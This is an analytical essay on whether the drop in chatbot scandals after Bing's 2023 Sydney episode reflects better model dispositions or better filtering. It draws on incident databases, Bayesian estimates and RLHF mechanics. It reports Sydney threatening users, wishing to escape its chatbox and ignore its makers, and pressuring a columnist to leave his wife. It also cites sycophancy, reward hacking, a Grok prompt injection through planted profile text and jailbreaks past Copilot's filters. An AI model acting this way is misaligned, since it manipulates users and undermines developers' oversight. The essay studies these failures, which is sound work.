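# Whether fewer chatbot scandals show alignment progress or better filtering

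## The Bing episode of 2023 and three explanations for the quiet that followed

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Companies turn them into chatbots that answer questions and hold conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made such chatbots popular. Chatbots have at times insulted, threatened or misled the people using them. Most of these failures get little attention, but one becomes a scandal when it spreads widely online or in the press, usually through screenshots. "Incident" is a broader term for any recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, whether or not many people heard of it.

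Since early 2023, the leading AI companies' main general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, seem to have produced fewer lurid scandals. (The decline is less clear if one counts Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which has had notorious failures.) If the apparent decline came from better behavior by the models themselves, it would show progress in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. But the models may have changed little if separate programs now catch the bad replies before anyone sees them. People usually measure the change against a chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023.

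### What Bing's chatbot did

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot, and opened it to a limited group of users. By 10 February the press was reporting that a user had tricked the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions, according to a timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* by the programmer Willison. Marvin von Hagen, who had posted those instructions on Twitter, later asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It found his post through a web search and replied, "My rules are more important than not harming you." *AI #1*, by the blogger thezvi, collects this exchange and many others from the same fortnight. When one user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and added, "You have not been a good user." In a long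 exchange with a reporter from the Associated Press, it compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence that the reporter was involved in a murder in the 1990s.

The most famous conversation took place on the evening of Valentine's Day, between the chatbot and Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots of other people testing the chatbot's limits. His own session lasted about two hours and ran to some 10,000 words. Pringle (2023), in *‘I want to be alive 😈’*, recounted from the transcript that it started tamely. Then Roose asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for a person's hidden, repressed side. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, to ignore the Bing team and to "escape the chatbox". It listed destructive acts that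 it might commit, such as hacking into websites and spreading false content. Later it told him, as a secret, that its name was really Sydney and that it was in love with him. Roose answered that he was happily married. "You're married, but you're not happy," it replied, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it.

Roose may have brought some of this about himself. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared such a model to an improvising actor, who takes up whatever a partner offers. thezvi similarly thought the dark wishes were a perfectly good answer to a question about a shadow self. This reading explains the wishes well, but it is less convincing for the declarations of love, which continued despite Roose's efforts to stop them, and it hardly explains the quarrel over the *Avatar* film, which grew out of an ordinary search.

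Microsoft gave a narrower account in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the chatbot's first week. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of fifteen or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called it disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone.

*The New York Times* put the story on its front page, Roose's column came up in congressional hearings, and someone named a craft beer "Sydney Loves Kevin". Much the same behaviour had been reported three months earlier, but almost no one noticed. On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had become rude and then called her "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were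 authentic, but noted their likeness to what Roose and others saw in February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing, and an old codename for a chat feature that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". If Gupta's report is genuine, Microsoft already had evidence of the behaviour on its own forum, but it became a scandal only when a columnist with a large readership wrote about it.

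### The tame year

In February 2024, Roose looked back on the aftermath in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*. Microsoft had neutralised Sydney's outbursts and added new guardrails. Other companies had stripped out "anything resembling a strong personality", and Roose had heard that engineers at one of them made not breaking up his marriage their top priority for a coming release. He called the year, in some respects, "surprisingly tame". He had tested dozens of chatbots, looking for a glimmer of Sydney, and found nothing close. The most common complaint he now heard was that chatbots were boring. Even Grok, which Musk had promoted as a sassy alternative, struck him as feeble.

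Roose thought the reasons were largely commercial. The AI companies sell to large corporate clients who will not tolerate outbursts, and they fear regulators, lawsuits and bad press. The methods he named were reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles.

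This is one observer's account, though that observer was well placed and actively looking for problems. There was also a counterexample the same month, when users circulated prompts that made Copilot, Microsoft's new name for the Bing chatbot, threaten them and encourage suicide. Some thought Sydney had come back. Microsoft answered that these users had deliberately tried to get past its safety filters and that nobody would see such replies in normal use. Even if that was true, we can't tell from it how much the underlying model had changed.

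### Four layers, and one bad reply

A company builds an assistant in four layers. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It can then continue almost any kind of writing, such as a manual, a quarrel or a villain's monologue. The second is post-training, in which the company uses examples, ratings and rewards to make one character, the helpful assistant, much more probable than the others. This layer includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question, and the company trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer. It then adjusts the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly.

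The remaining layers do not change the model itself. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company puts before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's input or output and can block it. In its account of the safeguards on Bing, Microsoft (2023) defines "classifiers" as machine learning models that sort data into labelled categories. A filter typically consists of a classifier and a rule for what to do with each category.

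Each layer offered a chance to stop the sentence "You're married, but you're not happy."

Pretraining offered the least room to prevent a repeat. Lines like Sydney's are common in novels, film scripts and internet forums. A company can leave some of that text out, but a model trained without any examples of manipulative lovers would understand fiction poorly and give poor advice to someone living with one. Models therefore still learn from such text, and those trained since February 2023 also learn from web pages about Sydney. In August 2024 a Twitter user, xlr8harder, showed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the text predictor before post-training, could imitate Sydney and rant about Roose.

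Post-training could have made the sentence very improbable. A rater who saw it next to a polite change of subject would choose the change of subject, and after training on many such choices the model would rarely produce anything similar. But this depends on what the raters see. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft manager on the Bing project, wrote on Twitter at the time that most chats lasted one to three turns, and that the team had only recently discovered how the chatbot drifted in long ones. Training on short, practical exchanges may do little to prevent that drift in the second hour of an intimate conversation.

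Microsoft could have used the system prompt to tell the model not to profess feelings for users. Such instructions have some effect, but they are only more text for the model to continue, and everything the user types afterward also influences the output. For example, Bing's prompt included an instruction not to disclose the alias Sydney, but the chatbot disclosed it to Roose as a secret.

A filter could have deleted the sentence if its designers had thought of a category for it. During Roose's session, when the chatbot wrote out its list of destructive acts, a filter replaced the message with a stock apology. Roose then asked what might hypothetically satisfy the shadow self, and the chatbot wrote a similar list, which the filter left in place. The declarations of love also stayed. They didn't mention hacking or weapons, and they contained no slurs.

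The filter was also slow. The philosopher Seth Lazar filmed the chatbot threatening him and then deleting the threat, and thezvi included the video in the roundup. If the filter had checked the text before showing it, the public would not have seen that threat, even though the model would have been the same.

### Gwern Branwen's conjecture

Bing's failures were puzzling because ChatGPT, a closely related system, seldom behaved this way unless users worked hard to trick it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, raised the question in Communications of the ACM soon after the launch. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gave the best-known answer, a conjecture, in a forum comment that thezvi quoted at length. Willison (2023), in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, called it speculation but said it matched some of his own suspicions.

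Gwern proposed that Sydney was an early GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, and that it had never gone through OpenAI's RLHF. On this view, Microsoft had received a largely raw model and trained it quickly on sample dialogues. Gwern argued that ChatGPT was barely two and a half months old, which was too little time for Microsoft to build its own rating process from nothing, and that OpenAI had little reason to share its own. Gwern also cited Sydney's behaviour. A model that only imitates dialogues will continue whatever kind of dialogue it is in, so a slightly hostile exchange becomes more hostile, and each strange reply makes the next more likely. Sydney spiralled in this way, while ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner. Sydney also repeated itself, as raw models do, and its behaviour got worse when its web searches returned articles about its own misconduct.

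Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the model was an early version of GPT-4, so that part was right. Later reports also support the claim that the launch was rushed. Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* story that OpenAI had feared an early launch would produce odd answers. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of OpenAI that touched on the Indian trial. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which an OpenAI employee told a board member of a "breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version without completing a required safety review. The Indian outlet Madhyamam summarized the same investigation in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, reporting that OpenAI had advised against the test.

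None of this establishes that Microsoft left out the preference training, and one account contradicts the conjecture. In late 2023, Charles Duhigg wrote in *The New Yorker* that hundreds of workers had compared pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4, as is done in RLHF. Gwern suspected that Duhigg's sources were describing work from after the scandal. That is possible, since Parakhin mentioned "RLHFed models" in early March 2023, when Bing gained a choice of chat styles. The idea that Microsoft skipped RLHF remains a plausible guess, but Microsoft has not published a record of Sydney's training that would settle the matter.

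If the guess is right, the contrast between Sydney and ChatGPT is good evidence that post-training can remove threats and declarations of love from everyday conversations. But it does not show whether the training changed how the model behaves in general or only how it replies in the kinds of conversation the raters had seen.

### Three explanations

There are three main explanations for the quiet after Sydney. The most hopeful is that models have acquired better dispositions. A disposition is how a model tends to behave across many situations, including ones it was never trained or tested on. On this view, a current assistant does not try to break up marriages because post-training has made it treat people decently in general, and it would do so even in a conversation its developers had not imagined.

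The second explanation is that companies have changed the outputs only on the surface. Training may have taught a model to start its replies well, or to refuse certain familiar requests, while leaving most of what it learned in pretraining unchanged. System prompts and filters then prevent much of the remaining bad output. Microsoft's quickest remedy in February 2023, a cap on the length of chats, was a surface fix of this kind. It ended conversations before the point where Sydney usually appeared.

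Another explanation is migration, in which familiar kinds of failure become rarer in flagship assistants and then appear in other companies' systems, new products or new media. Roose had already noticed early signs of this. Replika and Character.AI, two smaller companies, were building successful businesses on chatbots with strong personalities, and open-source projects offered models with fewer restrictions. A Chevrolet dealership in California had a customer service bot on its website that ran on ChatGPT, and pranksters got it to offer them new SUVs for a dollar.

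All three explanations can be partly true, even of a single company. It might have trained its model to stop threatening people, rely on a filter to block instructions for making weapons, and release a voice product that fails in ways its text chatbot no longer does. But the explanations lead to different expectations when the model or its surroundings change.

| What changes | Better dispositions | Surface shaping | Migration |
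|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the filters | Replies stay mostly decent | Bad replies return, at once or under light pressure | No clear expectation for the flagship assistant; products that never had good filters fail often |
| The situation is unfamiliar | Good behaviour mostly carries over | Failures return where the training examples run out | Failures gather in the uses and media that companies know least |
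| Someone trains the model further, for an unrelated purpose | Good behaviour survives | A little training undoes it | Old failures reappear in versions that other developers have altered |
| The same company launches a new kind of product | The product behaves well from the start | Early failures, until the company adds new examples and filters | Familiar failures appear in the new product while the old one stays quiet |

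Surface shaping and migration lead to nearly the same expectation in the last row, so a bad product launch counts against better dispositions without deciding between the other two. Launches are also hard to interpret because a new product often contains a different model, as Bing did. ChatGPT had been public for more than two months, mostly without such outbursts, when Bing launched with a related model and began threatening people. If Gwern was right that this model had missed the training that made ChatGPT polite, its failures don't show how well ChatGPT's good behaviour would have carried over to a search engine.

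## Whether scandals have declined, and how much a decline would prove

The impression that chatbot scandals have become rarer comes mainly from the memories of people who follow the subject, such as Roose. No public authority publishes a count. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report incidents, but only the most serious ones, as Booth noted in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026). Anyone who wants to check the impression has to use journalists' lists of blunders and databases that record AI incidents of every kind.

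### A list of scandals, 2023 to 2026

The table below lists widely reported failures of general-purpose text chatbots, selected by hand. More than half of the rows come from three collections by journalists: a Quartz slideshow that runs to early 2024, Tech.co's *AI Gone Wrong*, which runs to February 2026, and Indicator's *35 notable AI fails from 2025*. The other rows come from news reports, lawsuits and the AI Incident Database, a public archive. Someone else using the same sources would choose somewhat different rows.

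In the last column, "conduct" means hostile, hateful, fawning or bizarre replies, "error" means a false statement, and "harm" means a reported injury, death or crime that followed someone's use of the chatbot. Most of the harm rows rest on allegations that no court has yet decided.

| Date | Product | Company | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Bing chatbot | Microsoft | Threatened users and urged a columnist to leave his wife | Conduct |
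| Feb 2023 | Bard | Google | Gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in its own advertisement | Error |
| Apr 2023 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Falsely listed a law professor among accused sexual harassers | Error |
| Jun 2023 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Invented court cases that two lawyers then cited, for which a judge fined them | Error |
| Feb 2024 | Copilot | Microsoft | Told a user who asked about ending his life that he might have nothing to live for | Conduct |
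| Feb 2024 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Answered in gibberish because of a software bug | Conduct |
| Apr 2024 | Grok | xAI | Accused a basketball player of vandalising houses with bricks | Error |
| Nov 2024 | Gemini | Google | Told a student in Michigan to die | Conduct |
| Mar 2025 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Falsely said that a Norwegian man had murdered his children | Error |
| Apr 2025 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew an update | Conduct |
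| May 2025 | Grok | xAI | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted | Conduct |
| Jul 2025 | Grok | xAI | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | Conduct |
| Aug 2025 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Suggested a salt substitute that poisoned a man | Harm |
| Aug 2025 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Faced a lawsuit from parents over their teenage son's suicide | Harm |
| Nov 2025 | Grok | xAI | Called Elon Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James | Conduct |
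| Nov 2025 | Grok | xAI | Made up evidence about the 2015 Bataclan attack in Paris | Error |
| Mar 2026 | Gemini | Google | Faced a lawsuit from a family over a man's death | Harm |
| Mar 2026 | Gemini | Google | Misidentified a real photograph of graves in Iran, as Grok also did | Error |
| Mar 2026 | Grok | xAI | Called a real video of Israel's prime minister a fake | Error |
| Apr 2026 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Came under criminal investigation in Florida over a university shooting | Harm |
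| Aug 2026 | Grok | xAI | Posted obscene accusations against Musk after users planted text in their profiles | Conduct |
| Aug 2026 | Grok | xAI | Gave nonsensical replies because of a technical glitch | Conduct |
| Sep 2026 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Faced a lawsuit from British Columbia over a mass shooting | Harm |

The yearly totals depend heavily on whether one includes Grok.

| Year | All rows | Without Grok | Conduct only | Conduct only, without Grok |
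|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2025 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2026 (to November) | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

If Grok is included, scandals became more common. Without Grok, the total is flat at three or four a year. A decline appears only if one excludes Grok and counts only failures of conduct, though that is the kind of failure that made Sydney famous. The last flagship assistant on the list to turn hostile toward a user was Gemini, in November 2024. ChatGPT's flattery followed in April 2025, and the list has no conduct failures for 2026.

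That decline is based on very few scandals. If they occurred at random, at a steady rate of five in four years, almost three in ten years would have none. So the empty cell for 2026 is weak evidence that anything has changed.

The kind of failure that makes news has changed more clearly. In 2023 and 2024, most of the rows without Grok concern something a chatbot wrote that anyone could find absurd or shocking at a glance. From August 2025, most concern injuries, deaths and crimes, which the public learned of through doctors, police and lawsuits. One of these, the Gemini lawsuit of March 2026, resembles the Sydney affair, and Fortune used the phrase "AI wife" in its headline. But Roose published his conversation with Sydney within days, while the allegations about Gemini became public only after the user had died.

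Rows can also cover very different amounts of misconduct. Willison's timeline of the Bing launch lists four embarrassments between 10 and 16 February 2023, including an outburst after someone showed the chatbot an article about itself. All four share one row with Roose's conversation. Early 2023 would look much worse in a count of bad replies than in a count of episodes, and so would the days in July 2025 when Grok was praising Hitler.

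The journalists' lists also have gaps and mistakes. Indicator left out deliberate misuse, self-harm and sexual images because its author was interested in accuracy. Tech.co dates Google's advice to eat a small rock every day to May 2025, but it appeared in May 2024. The table above omits that answer because it came from AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results, rather than from a chatbot.

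Many other embarrassments fall outside the table for similar reasons. In January 2024, delivery company DPD's customer service bot swore at a customer and wrote a poem about its own uselessness. A chatbot for businesses in New York City told them that some illegal practices were legal. Indicator describes a teddy bear with a built-in AI model that told children where to find knives. Grok's sexualised pictures of real people, for which Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it in January 2026, were probably a bigger scandal than anything in the table for that year. Including such cases would make a general decline even harder to find, and they suggest that some failures have moved rather than stopped.

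### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database has collected cases since 2020. Members of the public and specialists submit news reports, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part and merge reports of the same event into one numbered entry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. Totals for past years keep changing because editors still add old cases.

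New entries have come in faster since then. The database assigned 101 numbers between August and October 2025 (Atherton 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*), 108 in the following three months (Atherton's next roundup), and 148 between May and July 2026. By late November 2026 the numbering had reached at least 1783, so the database had added at least 165 more entries in about four months.

Few of these entries look like the Sydney affair. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 entries from May to July by theme. Scams and impersonation made up the largest group, with 27, followed by political influence operations, with 25. Only 11 concerned chatbots and risks such as self-harm or violence, and at least eight of those described events from before 2026. Most were about crimes allegedly planned with a chatbot's help or delusions a chatbot had allegedly reinforced. The AI Incident Database's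 *Chatbots* page from that autumn has a similar mix, along with a copyright dispute over song lyrics. It also has an entry for Claude, which is missing from the table of scandals. A teenage hiker in British Columbia needed a helicopter rescue after reportedly following Claude's directions.

Atherton, who edits the database, warns readers against treating such groups as measures of how often harm occurs. They partly reflect what the editors chose to research. After seeing reports about manipulated videos in Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and then worked backward through older coverage. As a result, the batch contains at least fifteen entries about Kosovo, more than its whole chatbot group. That count is not evidence that AI failures were unusually common in Kosovo in 2026. An editor who spent the same weeks reading old forum posts about rude chatbots could produce a similar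 surge in entries about them.

The news reports submitted to the database are a biased sample of incidents. Atherton told Booth that recorded incidents have increased partly because of closer media scrutiny of AI, that journalists cover only some real incidents, and that people submit only some of that coverage. Stanford HAI adds that the database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases.

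The entries in the AI Incident Database also differ greatly in scale. *Incident 1253* is a single entry covering OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on the chatbot. A false announcement on Facebook that a Kannada film actor had died is also a single entry.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger collection. Its software gathers news reports in many languages and labels each event automatically. According to Stanford HAI, the OECD recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, the highest monthly number up to then. The OECD's running total, which also includes "hazards" (events that could plausibly lead to harm), was about 14,700 in early May 2026, 17,000 by mid-September and 19,600 in early December. The total grew by roughly 17 events a day over the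 summer and 33 a day in the autumn.

Yet OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also reports that incidents have gone down as a share of all AI news. This is the closest any of the databases comes to showing a general decline, but the share compares incidents with news coverage, when the relevant comparison would be with use. It falls when journalists write more about AI companies' profits, products or mathematical discoveries, even if chatbots behave as before.

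The incidents and hazards also include entries that may belong in a monitor of AI risk but are not bad replies from a chatbot. On 2 December 2026, for example, the new entries included a Dutch company's lawsuit over training data, a Greek prime minister's talk to students about fake videos, and a warning by Musk that AI might cause human extinction.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a language model to sort every case in the AI Incident Database by type of harm, cause and severity. They report that systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. The share of incidents that people caused on purpose grew every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share that came from a system's lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period. Booth reports that during 2025, incidents of AI-generated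 misinformation and discrimination decreased while those arising from people's interactions with chatbots increased.

A falling share for poor capability or robustness could mean that models became more reliable, but fraudsters could have produced the same fall by making more fake videos. The yearly total roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, so a category could lose half its share and still have about twice as many incidents. MIT calls the trends indicative and warns of bias from voluntary reporting. It also reports that the language model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, so some labels are bound to be wrong.

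A failure rate is the number of bad replies divided by the number of conversations. The databases contain only a filtered sample of the bad replies and no count of conversations. The same is true of the incidents involving AI agents that researchers have gathered from posts on X. Stanford HAI does report one figure with a proper denominator, from a survey it ran with the consultancy McKinsey. Eight per cent of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among the organisations that had any, the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. But the survey covered all kinds of organisations and all their AI systems, so we can learn little from it about flagship assistants.

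The AI companies hold the conversation logs and could estimate the rate for their own products, but they publish little that outsiders can compare. Stanford HAI checked which leading models had reported results for a set of common safety and responsibility tests. Most results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had them for more than two tests. The companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps in what they disclose about their models' effects after release.

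### From scandals back to a failure rate

Without direct figures, one can at least work out what a given change in scandals would imply. A bad reply becomes a scandal only if someone has the conversation, the chatbot fails in a striking way, the user shares the result, and the press or a large online audience picks it up. The expected number of scandals is therefore a product:

scandals = conversations × rate of striking failures × chance of being shared × chance of being picked up

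Each chance applies only to cases that passed the previous step. For example, the last factor is the chance that a failure is picked up once a user has shared it. The formula simplifies by counting every publicised conversation as a separate scandal, although the press merged dozens of Bing conversations into one story.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbot use grows 100-fold while the number of scandals halves. Growth in use alone would have produced 100 times as many scandals, so the other three factors together must have fallen 200-fold. Now suppose that people have lost interest in odd chatbot replies, making a striking failure 20 times less likely to be shared and picked up. The failure rate must then have fallen 10-fold.

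The answer depends entirely on the guess about how much of the fall in scandals per conversation is due to lost novelty. If lost novelty explains a 2-fold fall, the failure rate has dropped 100-fold. If it explains a 200-fold fall, the failure rate has not changed. If it explains a 400-fold fall, chatbots now fail twice as often per conversation as they used to, even though they produce half as many scandals.

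The formula does support the optimists in one way, because when use grows, even a flat number of scandals looks like an improvement. Only a small group of testers could use the new Bing when it caused its uproar, while ChatGPT and Gemini now have enormous audiences. Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi told NPR in 2023 that more use also uncovers failures that laboratory tests miss. With so many more users, far stranger situations than Roose's must arise every day, yet the table above has no more than four scandals a year, excluding Grok. At least one of the remaining factors must have fallen a long way.

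Lost novelty is a serious possible explanation for a decline in scandals. In February 2023, a wrong answer about a telescope made an advertisement for Bard notorious. By May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) treated confident errors as a familiar feature of the technology. It describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes. The harder they pushed back, the more the model used techniques such as flattery to win them over, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing." Sydney's argument about what year it was, a similar but less polite exchange, made news around the world, while Axios gave the Harvard finding a paragraph in an article about accuracy.

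Some chatbot glitches still attract attention, though. In December 2026, Emma, a talking chatbot from the start-up Nuance Labs, went viral for breaking into strange sounds when a user asked it to repeat the letter A a hundred times (Ameesha S, 2026, *AI Chatbot 'Emma' Breaks Into Eerie Laughter*). A new product with a voice and a face can apparently still get attention for a glitch that might pass unnoticed in an established text chatbot. If so, novelty wears off separately for each product, and the guess of 20-fold would be too low for ChatGPT and too high for a new product.

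Grok also shows how much the last two factors can differ between products. It answers many users in public posts on X, so a bad reply is public without anyone having to share a screenshot. Its connection with Musk also makes reporters keen to write about it. IBTimes UK first covered the profile trick in August 2026 and published *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) three days later. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) followed less than a week after that. In November, Landymore's *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (2026) covered even a fairly mild reply that criticized Musk for associating with a Nazi. That reply is not in the table because it is hard to call a failure.

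Grok's eight rows therefore can't show on their own that it fails more often than its rivals. It probably does, at least in conduct, since no other assistant on the list repeatedly praised Hitler in public. But an equally bad reply in a private ChatGPT conversation would have been much less likely to reach the press. Even a failure that someone shares can go unnoticed for months, as Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney did.

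Even a well-measured fall in the rate of striking failures would not show whether the models themselves had changed. The rate in the formula covers only the failures users see, so it is the rate at which the model produces striking failures multiplied by the fraction that gets past the filters. A 10-fold fall could mean that the model produces a tenth as many, or that a new filter catches nine out of ten.

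The rate of striking failures also depends on who is using the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot fails strikingly in one of every hundred conversations with people who are trying to provoke it, and in one of every million with everyone else. If provokers start a tenth of all conversations, as might happen in the first weeks after a famous launch, the overall rate is about one in 1,000. If their share later drops to a hundredth as most people use the chatbot for homework and spreadsheets, the rate falls 10-fold, to about one in 10,000, even though neither the model nor its filters have changed.

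### How far a decline should change one's mind

Suppose nevertheless that scandals really have declined. The usual tool for judging whether this favours better dispositions over filters alone is Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a belief on new evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the decline would be under one explanation than under the other.

Better dispositions would make a decline very likely, though not certain, since growing use could cancel out the improvement. Call the probability 0.9. Filters around an unchanged model would also make a decline likely, since companies were determined to avoid another Sydney. Call that probability 0.8. For someone who began with even odds between the two explanations, the probability of better dispositions after seeing the decline is

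(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

The decline has moved this person from 50 to about 53 per cent. A sceptic who began at 20 per cent would end at about 22. Moving from even odds to 90 per cent confidence would take about nineteen independent pieces of evidence as weak as this one. Another year with few scandals would not count as independent evidence, because the filters that prevented scandals last year would probably still be running.

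These probabilities are also invented, and the 0.8 is the most open to argument. Microsoft's filter had missed Sydney's declarations of love, so one could reasonably argue that filters alone had only a 0.4 probability of producing the decline. The decline would then be reasonably good evidence of better dispositions, raising their probability to 69 per cent.

One reason to keep the figure high, however, is that companies learn from scandals which failures to prevent. In February 2024, after a run of errors at OpenAI and Google, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman wrote that public outcries were important for spurring companies to solve such problems and develop better alignment techniques, as Quartz reported. The outcries may well have led to better training, but a company can also learn from them exactly what to block. Whatever method it uses, it will work hardest on the failures that embarrassed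 it most, so one should expect those failures to disappear even if the model behaves no better in other situations.

The decline is more useful as evidence against the idea that nothing has improved. Suppose better dispositions, filters alone, and no real improvement in either seem equally likely beforehand. If there had been no improvement, the chance of a decline might be only 20 per cent, mostly because chatbot failures had lost their novelty. Seeing a decline then cuts the probability of no improvement from 33 to about 11 per cent, while better dispositions rise to 47 per cent and filters alone to 42. On these numbers, an observer can be fairly confident that the companies did something effective but still have little idea whether they improved the models' dispositions or only the filters.

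Distinguishing better dispositions from better filtering takes a more discriminating test, such as switching off the filters. If the probability of good behaviour in that test were 0.9 with better dispositions but only 0.2 with filters alone, one good result would raise someone's confidence in better dispositions from 50 to 82 per cent. Years of few reported scandals could not raise it nearly as much.

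## Evidence that post-training improved the models' dispositions

The best evidence for better dispositions comes from tests that AI companies run on models without filters before releasing them. If a model behaves well in these tests, filtering can't be the reason. To judge this evidence, readers first need some idea of how training could change a model's disposition.

### How examples become habits

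Pretraining leaves a model able to write in almost anyone's voice. Post-training usually begins with demonstrations, sample conversations in which the assistant behaves as the company wants. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each word of the sample reply slightly more probable given the words before it. This makes bad replies rarer only by making good ones more probable. Demonstrations also work best in the situations they cover, and few people would think to write one that starts in the middle of an argument about what year it is, like the one a user had with Bing.

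Ratings reach further, because the chatbot writes the replies and the raters see its own mistakes. The usual way of turning their choices into a reward assumes that each reply has a score, r, and that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two replies with equal scores should each win half the time, and a reply that is two points ahead should win about 88 per cent of the time. The reward model, which is the second model used in RLHF, learns scores that fit the raters' actual choices, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more probable. Companies usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, since the chatbot may otherwise end up writing strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. With that penalty, the ideal result of training is

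new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A model might answer a certain provocation with a threat once in every hundred tries. If β is 1 and the threat scores four points lower than a polite reply, training would ideally cut threats to about one in 5,400. The threat remains possible, and a different conversation starts from different probabilities. The outcome also depends on what the raters prefer, so if they prefer flattering answers, training makes flattery more common by the same arithmetic.

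Written principles can replace much of the human rating. In constitutional AI, one of the methods Roose named, the model drafts a reply, criticises it using a principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten replies serve as new demonstrations. A model then compares pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices train the reward model in place of people's. Anthropic calls its own principles Claude's constitution. A system card is a long account of a model's tests that a company publishes at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes post-training as an effort to make the assistant's behaviour fit that constitution. Anthropic still pays people to choose between replies and to try to provoke bad ones.

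Principles are of little use to a model that has no concept of "harmless". Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, told the newsletter Transformer that pretraining on human text produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that, on this view, post-training can draw on ideas of good conduct the model already has.

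These methods change the parameters that produce every reply, rather than adding a rule such as "never threaten anyone" to the model, so a change made for one kind of conversation also alters others. A limited number of examples could produce a disposition this way, but researchers have to test how far a given change spreads.

Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests alignment at Anthropic, describes an experiment in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Researchers trained a model on invented documents that listed the habits of a type of AI they called a "reward model sycophant". They then trained the model to show some of those habits, and it picked up the rest without further training. These habits were undesirable, but Hubinger hopes to use the same effect to instill good traits. A company could teach a model what a well-behaved AI is like in every respect, then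 train it directly on the traits that are easiest to check, and perhaps the model would pick up the others too.

Bad behavior can also spread. Hubinger reports that models have become more broadly misaligned after learning to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. But Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, wrote in the discussion under his essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that he has found what models learn to be narrower and more tied to context than he expected at this level of ability. If he is right, a company may have to correct many faults one at a time.

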